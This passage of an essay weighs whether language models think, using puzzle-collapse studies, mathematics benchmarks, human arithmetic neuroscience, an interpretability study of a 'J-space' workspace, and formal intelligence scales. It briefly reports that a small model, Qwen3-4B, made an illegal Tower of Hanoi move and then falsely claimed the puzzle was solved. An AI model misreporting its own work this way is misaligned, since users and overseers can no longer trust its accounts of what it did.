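His objection to River Crossing is stronger. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted them as failures. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of the puzzle are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

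Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and the models may have recalled a program, since many textbooks include one. The result still suggests that knowing a general method and carrying it out for thousands of moves are separate abilities.

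Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer reasoning model from Google. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position already reached. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting any closer to a solution.

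River Crossing gave the opposite result. Once the researchers removed the impossible cases, the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Difficulty therefore depended more on how few sequences worked than on how many moves a solution took.

Smaller models can fail in a cruder way. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt at the 7-disk puzzle by Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion adjustable values. The model made an illegal move at step 23 and continued. After 63 steps, it ended with the false claim that every disk was in place, although the puzzle takes at least 127 steps.

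All these tests used models from 2025, and the best models have since improved on other puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the best score the ARC Prize Foundation reported on its standard set-up rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% that September. The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence of a limit on language models in general, though it is good evidence about the models they tested.

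### What a failure can disprove

In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues claim only that reasoning models lack a general ability to reason beyond a certain complexity, and they say their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann cite the study as concluding that these models do not think, a stronger claim that its title suggests.

Keller and Eisenmann object to the stronger conclusion because it depends on thinking being all or nothing. If a system must either reason as well as a person or not reason at all, failing one task that people can do would show that it cannot reason. If reasoning comes in degrees, the same failure may show only that the system reasons less well, or less evenly, than people do. People also differ from one another in how well and how evenly they reason.

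They give a second example from research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In one version of the false-belief task, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what the finder thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the finder could see the popcorn, and the model often still answered "chocolate". He concluded that it probably had no theory of mind. Other researchers later found that many such mistakes came from failing to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly.

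But Keller and Eisenmann concede too much to the other side. Someone can have an all-or-nothing ability and still fail to use it correctly. A tired chess player, for example, may make an illegal move and still know the rules. Their own view that abilities come in degrees also proves less than it may seem to, because such an ability can still be completely absent, as Searle said understanding was in his adding machine. Whether abilities come in degrees matters less than what best explains the failure.

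In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorized the answers or cheated. In their view, a model that solves familiar problems but fails on slight variations deserves the same suspicion, unless something else explains the failures better.

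A language model's mistakes do not always show that it cannot reason. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters, so the difficulty has more to do with their input than their reasoning. Other mistakes resemble human ones. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died in the crash. Similarly, when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the story is about Noah, and this is not usually taken as evidence that they cannot reason.

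The model's failures on the Tower of Hanoi have at least two possible causes. It may not grasp the method, or it may lose track of where the disks are. It fails even when given the procedure, which suggests the second cause. Its success in writing a program to solve the puzzle is weaker evidence for the same cause. Many people would also lose track if they had to write out 1,023 moves without disks to look at. A program of a few lines would make no mistakes, but few would call it a better thinker than those people. Calculators and simple programs are best at carrying out long procedures exactly, so a failure to do this is weak evidence that a system does not think.

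### Success in research mathematics

Keller and Eisenmann note that in 2025 language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. FrontierMath, a collection of problems from the research institute Epoch AI, includes research-level problems in its hardest level, Tier 4. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 the institute published a corrected set of 43 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*) after finding many errors across the whole collection.

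In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, the technology news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems are now too easy to show differences between the best models.

Newer results go beyond set problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

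These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models only repeat what they have memorized, because a model could not have memorized a correct proof of something nobody had proved before. They also show that the collapse on long puzzles did not reflect a general limit on how hard a problem such systems can solve.

Checked proofs also give reason to doubt Stoljar and Zhang's second premise. Each step of a checked proof follows from earlier steps, axioms or known theorems. If the steps express what the model believes, many of its inferences are correct. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the model's beliefs, if it has any, are still about tokens. But then calling the model "not rational" has nothing to do with how well it reasons about mathematics, and no proof, however good, could count against the premise.

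A correct proof does not show how the model found it, though. A program that blindly tried millions of steps and kept those that Lean accepted might also find some proofs, and checking a finished proof would not show whether it was found this way. FrontierMath checks only final answers, so a model can get credit for a right answer reached by a faulty argument. Blind search becomes impractical as proofs get longer, for much the same reason that Block's table could not cover a long conversation. Success on many hard problems is therefore good evidence of some efficient method, but that method could be inference, association or something that psychology has no name for.

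The score also does not measure how much the model thinks. Astra solves problems that most people could not understand, just as a calculator does long divisions that most people would get wrong. Someone who ranks the calculator below a child despite its arithmetic needs more than Astra's mathematics to rank Astra above the child. Part of the further reason is the range of tasks Astra can do, since a calculator has no comparable range.

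### Full minds and lean beliefs

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest in the models' favour. In their 2025 book manuscript *Going the Whole Hog*, quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, which can know, believe, want and wonder about things. They take no position on whether it is conscious.

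Their defence relies on the fact that people make sense of chatbots by attributing many connected attitudes and abilities to them at once. Suppose a user asks for the sum of 36 and 59 and says that the model answered the question. If it really answered, it presumably understood the question, knew the sum and meant to give it. Each of these attributions supports the others, and together they describe something like a mind.

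A critic will object to the first step, because people also say that a calculator gives the answer, and they don't suppose that it understood a question. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a calculator lacks the rest of the network, since nobody can ask it what it meant or persuade it to check its result. On their view the largest gap is therefore between the calculator and the language model, whereas for Searle it is between the language model and the person. But the critic can still say that the model only produces the sentences that a system with such a network would produce. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for example, would not accept that it had answered anything.

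Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious view. They first consider the common objection that a model is "just predicting the next token", and reply that this describes the task without ruling out reasoning as a way of doing it. To predict what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system may have to draw the conclusion. Similarly, describing everything a person does as the firing of nerve cells would not show that people have no beliefs. The objection also predicts very little, because it fits any output. In contrast, the claim that a model can keep track of other people's beliefs implies that the model will succeed on new tests of that ability.

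They accept that facts about training can sometimes undermine a claim about a model's mind. If a model's output includes the sentence "I am in pain", its training on human descriptions of pain explains that sentence well enough, so the sentence is poor evidence of pain. But training on correct sums does not show that a model cannot add, although it may explain how the model became able to.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view they call modest inflationism. They hold that people can attribute undemanding mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to models, but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness. On Jerry Fodor's undemanding account, to believe something is to have an internal state with that content and the right effects on other states and on behaviour. Human beliefs may involve more, such as self-awareness or feeling. Grzankowski and colleagues propose that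 a state which meets only Fodor's conditions is an "F-belief", which is leaner but still truly mental.

They recognise that this could make the view trivial. If "belief" means only whatever meets certain conditions, a model that meets them has beliefs by definition. They answer that the conditions pick out a real kind of mental state rather than an arbitrary one. That answer needs more support, because a sceptic can accept that models have F-beliefs but compare those states to Dennett's rubber frog rather than his tadpole. The conditions must also exclude the thermostat, or at least explain what makes its three beliefs different. The phrase "the right effects" may do this, since a thermostat's state affects only a switch, while a person's belief can combine with many others.

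### Rapaport and the Turing test again

More than thirty years after his exchange with Hauser about the pocket calculator, Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, set out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Whatever passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current language models pass the Turing test.
3. Current language models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think.

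The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues use "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that joins pieces of language according to how often they occur together, without regard to meaning. Rapaport remarks that a brain, at bottom, only fires nerve cells, yet nearly everyone agrees that this produces meaning, and he asks whether stochastic parroting might too. If so, models could be stochastic parrots and still think, which would make the third claim false.

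According to Rapaport, whether the second claim is true depends on the judge. An ordinary user who has a friendly chat with a model may take it for an intelligent being, perhaps without realizing that the chat amounts to a Turing test. An expert who probes the model for weaknesses may find that it lacks some features of human thought. Rapaport shares some of the experts' doubts. Predicting the next word is not the same as predicting what would make a true sentence, and he quotes the example that people are more likely to see the phrase "pigs fly" than "pigs walk".

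The question is harder for him because his earlier scale roughly equated maximal thinking with passing the Turing test. On that scale, a model that passes would think maximally, even if it lacked abilities that every child has. In the newer paper he accepts that language models may not be intelligent, and he follows Turing in treating the test as a replacement for questions about intelligence. He argues that it matters more whether people take a model to be intelligent, because they will then rely on its output.

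That may be right as a warning to users, but it does not settle whether the model thinks. People can wrongly take a system to be intelligent, as some users of ELIZA did in the 1960s. Rapaport also imagines visitors from another planet who converse exactly as a language model does. He thinks people would have to judge the visitors and the model alike, and would probably call the visitors intelligent. Block would add that people should change their minds if the visitors turned out to be using a table of stored replies.

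## How the human brain calculates and thinks

A person who adds 36 and 59 in their head uses remembered facts, a step-by-step procedure and a rough sense of size. Researchers know less about how the brain does this than about how a language model adds, because they can't switch off a person's nerve cells a few at a time to see what changes. Instead, they time people's answers, study their mistakes, record activity from patients' brains and test people with brain damage.

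### Facts, procedures and estimates

Most adults remember that 6 and 9 make 15. To add 36 and 59 they have to combine facts like this one, and there are several ways to do it:

- *Columns:* 6 + 9 = 15, so keep the 5 and carry the 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.
- *Tens first:* 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15, and 80 + 15 = 95.
- *Rounding:* 36 + 60 = 96, and 96 − 1 = 95.

Many people can also see straight away that the answer is a little under 100. This estimate is too rough to distinguish 95 from 94, but it rules out 905.

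Response times are the main evidence that people work in steps. Adults take longer and make more mistakes on a sum with a carry, such as 36 + 59, than on a similar sum without one, such as 36 + 53. Someone who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 answers 85, which has the correct last digit but is ten too low. Carrying becomes even harder when people have to remember something else at the same time, such as a string of letters.

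Adults are also slower at 6 + 9 than at 2 + 3, but psychologists disagree about why. Small sums come up more often, so people may remember them better. Or some people may work out 6 + 9 with a shortcut, such as 6 + 10 − 1. Mistakes in multiplication are clearer evidence of recall. People who get 6 × 8 wrong often answer 42 or 54, which are the answers to 6 × 7 and 6 × 9. Adding one 6 too few or too many would give the same wrong answers, but people often answer too quickly to have been adding sixes.

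People estimate when they check sums. They reject 36 + 59 = 142 faster than 36 + 59 = 97. If they always worked out the total first, both would take about the same time. They also tend to reject an even total faster when the answer should be odd. Language models have neurons that track whether an answer is odd or even, and people seem to use the same shortcut, at least for checking.

*Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations* reports on 20 candidates for epilepsy surgery who had electrodes in their brains. They judged whether short calculations, such as 8 − 3 + 2 = 6, were correct. On average they responded in one second and got 83% right, though individual scores ranged from 47%, about what guessing would give, to 96%. The numbers appeared as digits, words, dots on dice or fingers. For the easier calculations, speed and accuracy did not differ significantly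 between these formats. That fits the idea that the brain converts different notations into a common form before it calculates.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the brain represents numbers in three forms. His triple-code model, as *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* describes it, has a visual code for digits, a verbal code for number words and calculation in words, and an approximate code for quantity. To add 36 and 59, a person might use the visual code to read "36", the verbal code to recall "six and nine is fifteen", and the approximate code to sense that the total is nearly 100.

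Brain scans link these codes to different parts of the brain. According to *The Influence of verbalization on the pattern of cortical activation*, the sense of quantity depends on the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of each half of the brain. Remembered facts are thought to depend on the nearby left angular gyrus. But the intraparietal sulcus is also involved in visual attention and spatial short-term memory, so activity there during a sum doesn't prove that someone is estimating.

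### Nerve cells for addition and subtraction

A brain scan blends the activity of many thousands of nerve cells. Electrodes can pick out single cells, but surgeons place them in people's brains only for medical reasons, such as locating the source of epileptic seizures. *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain* (Kutter, Boström and colleagues, 2022) reported recordings from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that is important for memory. Some cells were more active during addition and others during subtraction. According to *Recruitment of the premotor cortex during arithmetic operations by the monkey*, this activity did not depend on how the operation was written, so the cells were not just responding to the shape of a plus sign.

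The code differed between two neighbouring areas. In the hippocampus it was static, meaning the same cells signalled "add" throughout the sum. In the parahippocampal cortex it was dynamic, with different addition cells taking over from one another during a single sum. The University of Bonn compared this to a calculator whose plus key keeps moving. Researchers can distinguish the two codes by training a program to recognize addition from the cells' activity at one moment and testing it on their activity at a later moment. The program still recognizes addition if the code is static, but not if it is dynamic.

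Kutter and colleagues think the two areas do different jobs in arithmetic, but the recordings don't establish what those jobs are or how the brain gets from 6 and 9 to 15. A cell that signals "add" may do no more of the adding than a calculator's plus key does. The recordings show only that a cell is active while a person adds, which is a weaker kind of evidence than researchers have for language models. When researchers switched off 28 neurons in one model, its accuracy at addition collapsed, which showed that those neurons matter to how it adds.

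### Whether the brain is a computer

It seems natural to say that such cells help the brain to compute a sum. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that no fact about the brain's physics could make this true. The argument came about ten years after the Chinese room and is separate from it. The Chinese room was supposed to show that symbols don't have meaning just because a system handles them by rules. Here Searle claims that physical states aren't symbols in the first place unless someone treats them as symbols:

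1. A digital computer is a system whose states someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and whose changes of state then follow a program.
2. Being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property, as having a certain mass is. A high voltage in a calculator counts as 1 because engineers decided that it would.
3. Therefore, whether something is a computer depends on an observer's interpretation.
4. Therefore, nobody could discover that the brain is a computer, as people discovered that the heart is a pump.

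Searle adds that almost everything is a computer by the usual definition. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. Similarly, if a calculator passes through four states as it adds 36 and 59, an observer could pick four successive arrangements of the molecules in a wall, label them with the names of those states, and claim that the wall has calculated 95.

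One reply is that this definition of computing is too loose. If the user had keyed in 58 instead of 59, the calculator would have gone through different states and reached 94. Nothing corresponds to keying 58 into the wall, and its molecules would have moved the same way regardless. A better definition would require each state to cause the next and each possible input to lead to the correct output. Searle credits such proposals to Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, and he thinks a tighter definition probably excludes the wall. But he says the deeper problem remains, because someone still has to assign a computational role to each state.

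The reply to Searle can go further than he allows, because a system's pattern of causes is a matter of physics and doesn't depend on how an observer labels its states. If someone swaps the labels 0 and 1, a calculator's AND gates count as OR gates, but each state still causes the same next state. Neuroscientists can therefore investigate whether the brain has a particular pattern of causes. They may still need an observer to say that the pattern is addition rather than some other function, which is the problem Kripke raised, but that problem affects brains and calculators alike. Searle gets a difference in kind between them only by adding that minds have content of their own, and he supports that claim with the Chinese room rather than with his argument that computation depends on an observer.

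### Calculation without grammar

Most people learn arithmetic through language, but some can still do it after losing most of their grammar. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes three such men, who had large areas of damage in the left half of the brain. Someone with such damage may know the words "man", "lion" and "chased" but be unable to tell from a sentence who chased whom. All three men could still calculate with written numerals, even when brackets determined the order of the steps. Brackets group numbers much as grammar groups words, so (36 + 59) × 2 is 190, but 36 + (59 × 2) is 154.

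Varley had earlier found that a man who had lost grammar could still pass the false-belief task, so the separation between thought and language may extend beyond numbers. Monkeys have no words, but they also have brain cells that respond to addition and subtraction. In the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, many of these cells went on to represent a movement, mostly of the right hand for addition and the left hand for subtraction.

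Other evidence points the opposite way. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that about 30% of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, and that earlier case studies consistently found the worst trouble in people with global aphasia, the most severe loss of language. This doesn't refute Varley's result, because a large stroke can damage two separate systems that lie close together. But if calculation required grammar, nobody could lose grammar and still calculate, so three people who have done so are stronger evidence on this question than many who have lost both.

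The result comes from adults who had learnt arithmetic before they lost language. The Psychologist, a magazine, points out that a child might still need language to acquire the skill, and Science News' *Math minus Grammar* expected the long debate about children to continue. A child may learn "six and nine is fifteen" as a string of words and later remember it in some other form. If so, the triple-code model, which includes a verbal code, would be consistent with the fact that some people can still calculate after losing most of their language.

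In 2024, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, with Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, argued that language is mainly a tool for communicating thoughts rather than for having them. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly when people read or listen, but very little when they do sums, solve logic puzzles or work out what someone else believes. Some people whose language is severely impaired by aphasia can still do such tasks. Some people with serious intellectual disabilities speak fluently, so good grammar does not guarantee good reasoning.

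If language and thought can occur separately in people, fluent language alone is weak evidence that a machine thinks. But a system trained only on text may still learn more than language. A model needs more than grammar to predict what comes after "36 + 59 =", and models do develop neurons for arithmetic. The human evidence is about which parts of the brain do which jobs, so it doesn't limit what a system can learn from text written by people who were thinking about numbers, animals and one another.

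### A workspace inside a language model

People are unaware of much of what their brains do. Someone who has added 36 and 59 can report carrying the 1, but cannot say how "fifteen" came to mind. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory to explain this, and Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of it for nerve cells. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialized systems that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all these systems. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it in the next task.

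In July 2026 a team at Anthropic reported something similar in the company's own models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Take the model's vector *h* at some layer, partway through a text.
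2. Calculate how a small change in *h* would alter the vectors in the last layer, at that point in the text and at later points.
3. Average the result over many positions in 1,000 passages, which gives a table of numbers, *J*, for that layer.
4. Use *J* to convert any vector from that layer into a score for each token.

In symbols, with *W* for the model's usual conversion from last-layer vectors to token scores,

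*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*, and scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*),

where "norm" rescales the vector. The averaging matters because it removes most effects that are peculiar to one passage. The highest scores go to words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that a few such words can describe the J-space.

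In their first experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Only 6% or 7% of the variation in a typical concept's vector lay in the J-space, but in similar tests, swapping that part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

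The J-space also contained calculations that the model never wrote down. When told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When Claude Opus 4.5 processed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest in turn, from earlier to later layers.

Changing these hidden steps can change the answer. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider". When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in the two larger models and 54% in the smallest. This is much better evidence that the model reasons in steps than its own account of its reasoning would be.

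Many tasks bypass the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model normally names Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made it name Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Short sums may also partly bypass the J-space. Swapping one small number for another often did not change the answer, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens does not capture how it represents them.

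The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in the text, across a band of layers. In the most severe version, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical or find an answer in a passage. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the working from the page instead of holding it in the J-space.

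This is roughly the reverse of Varley's result, in which three men lost grammar but could still calculate. The model kept its grammar but lost much of its unspoken reasoning. Fluency and reasoning therefore seem to depend on partly different mechanisms in both the men and the model. The separation is incomplete in the model, because its translations and summaries also got worse. Its workspace also appears to consist largely of words, whereas the men could reason after losing most of their words. But the lens detects only words that are single tokens, so it would have missed any other kind of workspace.

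### How similar the two workspaces are

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects replies from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond. One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the original paper's findings on a model from outside Anthropic.

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark and see many parallels with the human workspace, including the model's false account of how it adds. People also invent explanations for what they have done, so a mistaken report about one's own method doesn't separate models from people. In experiments on choice blindness, for instance, people often fail to notice that someone has switched the option they chose, and then give reasons for a choice they never made.

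Dehaene and Naccache also stress several differences. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, and either spreads widely or dies away. They call this ignition. Gurnee and colleagues had not tested for it in the first draft of their study. They then gave the model inputs that blended two countries' names. In the early layers, the internal state followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcome this result but think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated.

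The two workspaces may also differ in size. People can usually keep only three or four items in mind, while the J-space has about 25 active word directions at a time. But several of those directions can belong to one idea, and a later analysis suggested that the J-space holds about six separate ideas across all the layers. The brain's workspace probably relies on specialized cells with long connections, while the model's consists of patterns in ordinary neurons that also do other work.

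Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims the study might support. The weakest is that some of the model's internal states are available for report and reasoning, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these states form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the model has the workspace the theory describes, which broadcasts information to separate specialized modules. The study did not find such modules, though Butlin and colleagues are uncertain whether the human brain fits that description either.

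The commentators disagree about what these findings imply for consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences. The findings are more directly relevant to thinking, because they show that a model can carry a conclusion from one step to the next without writing it down.

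### Feedback, learning, memory and a body

Some differences between the brain and a language model are differences in amount, and others are differences in structure. Developers can reduce a few of the second sort by giving the model written working, a memory or tools:

| | Human brain | Language model in use | Type of difference | With memory or tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas held at once | Three or four | Perhaps six | Amount | Notes help both |
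| Feedback | Loops throughout the network | Only through the text it writes | Structure | Smaller |
| Learning | Connections keep changing | Weights stay fixed | Structure | Smaller |
| Memory of events | Lasts for years, with errors | Ends with the conversation | Structure | Largely vanishes |
| Body | Needs constant upkeep | None | Structure | Remains |
| Goals | Partly from bodily needs | From training and instructions | Structure | Remains |

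Feedback is a smaller difference between the brain and a language model than it seems. In the brain, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so activity can pass through the same areas many times. A language model's layers run once, from first to last, for each token. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that a loop that runs ten times does the same work as ten layers in a row, so a model with enough layers can imitate a short loop. For longer work, the model has to write tokens and read them back. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers can hold. Attention also lets the model reuse its earlier vectors, but only in later layers than the ones that produced them. A person can think about a problem for minutes without having to put each intermediate thought into words.

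Brains and language models differ more in how they learn. A child who learns to add 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 may still know the trick next week, and she gets faster with practice. A model can pick up the same trick during a conversation, but it won't remember it in the next one. It could reread the instructions from saved notes, but using them repeatedly would not make it better at following them. This difference comes partly from how companies run their models, since developers can train a model further.

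A store of notes is more useful for events. Dehaene and Naccache count the lack of episodic memory, the memory of particular events, among the main differences between Claude and a person. If the model can search records of past conversations, it can retrieve what a user said last month, perhaps more accurately than the user can. Some would say this is not really remembering, just as someone who reads about a forgotten holiday in an old diary learns what happened without remembering it. Within a single conversation, the model already has the advantage because it can go back to any earlier word, while a person's working memory fades within seconds.

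Of the differences between a language model and a brain, the lack of a living body is the one that tools reduce least. A camera and limbs would give a model a location and a way to act, but not hunger, pain or anything it must do to survive. Whether thought needs a living body is a separate question. Dehaene and Naccache also note that the brain stays active without a task, whereas a language model only reacts to input. A simple program could keep a model running by feeding its output back to it, but the model would still be working on goals that came from its training or from someone's instructions. That origin alone doesn't show that the goals are not its own. People don't choose to be hungry either, and a child who adds 36 and 59 is usually doing so because a teacher asked.

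## Proposed boundaries tested on every case

A typical head has about 100,000 hairs. Losing one of them doesn't make anyone bald, but losing all of them does. Small steps can therefore lead from a thing that has a property to a thing that lacks it, even though nobody can say which step makes the difference.

Philosophers explain this in several ways. Timothy Williamson holds that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs, which nobody can discover. Kit Fine holds that we can draw the line in many acceptable places, and that one step crosses it wherever we draw it. Others give statements degrees of truth. Suppose that "this person is not bald" starts with a truth value of 1, which falls by 1/100,000 with each hair lost. At every step, the claim that losing one more hair makes no difference is 99.999% true. That explains why the claim is so hard to reject, but the tiny errors add up to a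 completely false conclusion.

It isn't wholly true on any of these accounts that whenever one system in the series thinks, the slightly simpler system before it does too. The series version of the gradient argument needs that premise. Without it, a calculator may lack thought altogether even if nobody can find the point in the series where thought begins. People who believe in a difference in kind can also accept unclear cases. Hauser reports in his exchange with Rapaport that Searle counts cats and frogs among the things that have minds but isn't sure about grasshoppers.

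The quantity version rests on a count of mental abilities, not on the lack of a sharp line, and a calculator has at least one such ability. But having a little of what makes up a property is not always enough to have the property to a small degree. A man with three hairs, for example, has some hair but is still bald. Keller and Eisenmann support their continuum partly with evidence that cognitive capacity varies from person to person. That evidence shows that thinking comes in degrees among people, but not that the degrees continue down to calculators.

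None of this shows that the calculator doesn't think, but the gradient argument still needs a scale that measures thinking itself and gives the calculator a score above zero.

### Two formal scales

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a scale of intelligence for any system that can receive and send signals. The system, or agent, acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. The agent's result in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which is never more than 1. Its overall score combines its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

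Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

There are infinitely many environments, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they see a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

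A device that can only output 95 still scores above zero, because one possible environment gives rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, whatever the agent does. Every agent, including this device, receives a total reward of 1 there. If the shortest program for that environment is 20 bits long, the device scores at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A longer program would lower this minimum but never bring it to zero.

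A fixed output can even be the best policy. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Always guessing 1 wins half the time, and no player can do better on average, so guesses read from a slip of paper with a 1 on it would be as good as anyone's.

The scale gives every agent a positive score, including a calculator and the slip of paper at the end of Rapaport's series. It doesn't rank calculators highly, though. Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it can only play chess. A crude program that tallies which actions bring rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, and they suggest that people may not do much better than some learning programs,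 because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses. The score also doesn't depend on an agent's internal workings, so a lookup table scores the same as a system whose responses it copies in full.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The scores also depend on the programming language (strictly, the "reference machine") used to measure program length. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls this choice "highly nontrivial". If a one-bit program in the chosen language produces an environment that gives the full reward for outputting 95, that environment has a weight of 1/2, so the device that can only output 95 scores at least 1/2. Legg and Hutter expect program lengths to differ little between reasonable languages, but a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor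 of about a million.

The software engineer François Chollet proposed a very different scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because designers can build the skill in or supply it through enormous amounts of practice. His measure rates how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form, its score on one task is

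difficulty of the new situations it learns to handle / (built-in knowledge + experience).

A calculator never learns to handle anything new, so it scores zero, however many sums it gets right. An ordinary thermostat and a fixed lookup table also score zero. On this view, the calculator's skill comes from its designers' intelligence.

Both scales measure intelligence in degrees, but they differ on fixed devices, the case in dispute. One gives every device some intelligence, while the other gives fixed devices none. A scale can therefore help the gradient argument only if someone first shows that it measures thinking.

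### ARC-AGI-3 and the test set-up

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which turns his idea into puzzles. The latest are small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players receive no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

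The score for each level depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline is *h* moves and the system takes *a*, the score is

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that every person can. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed it.

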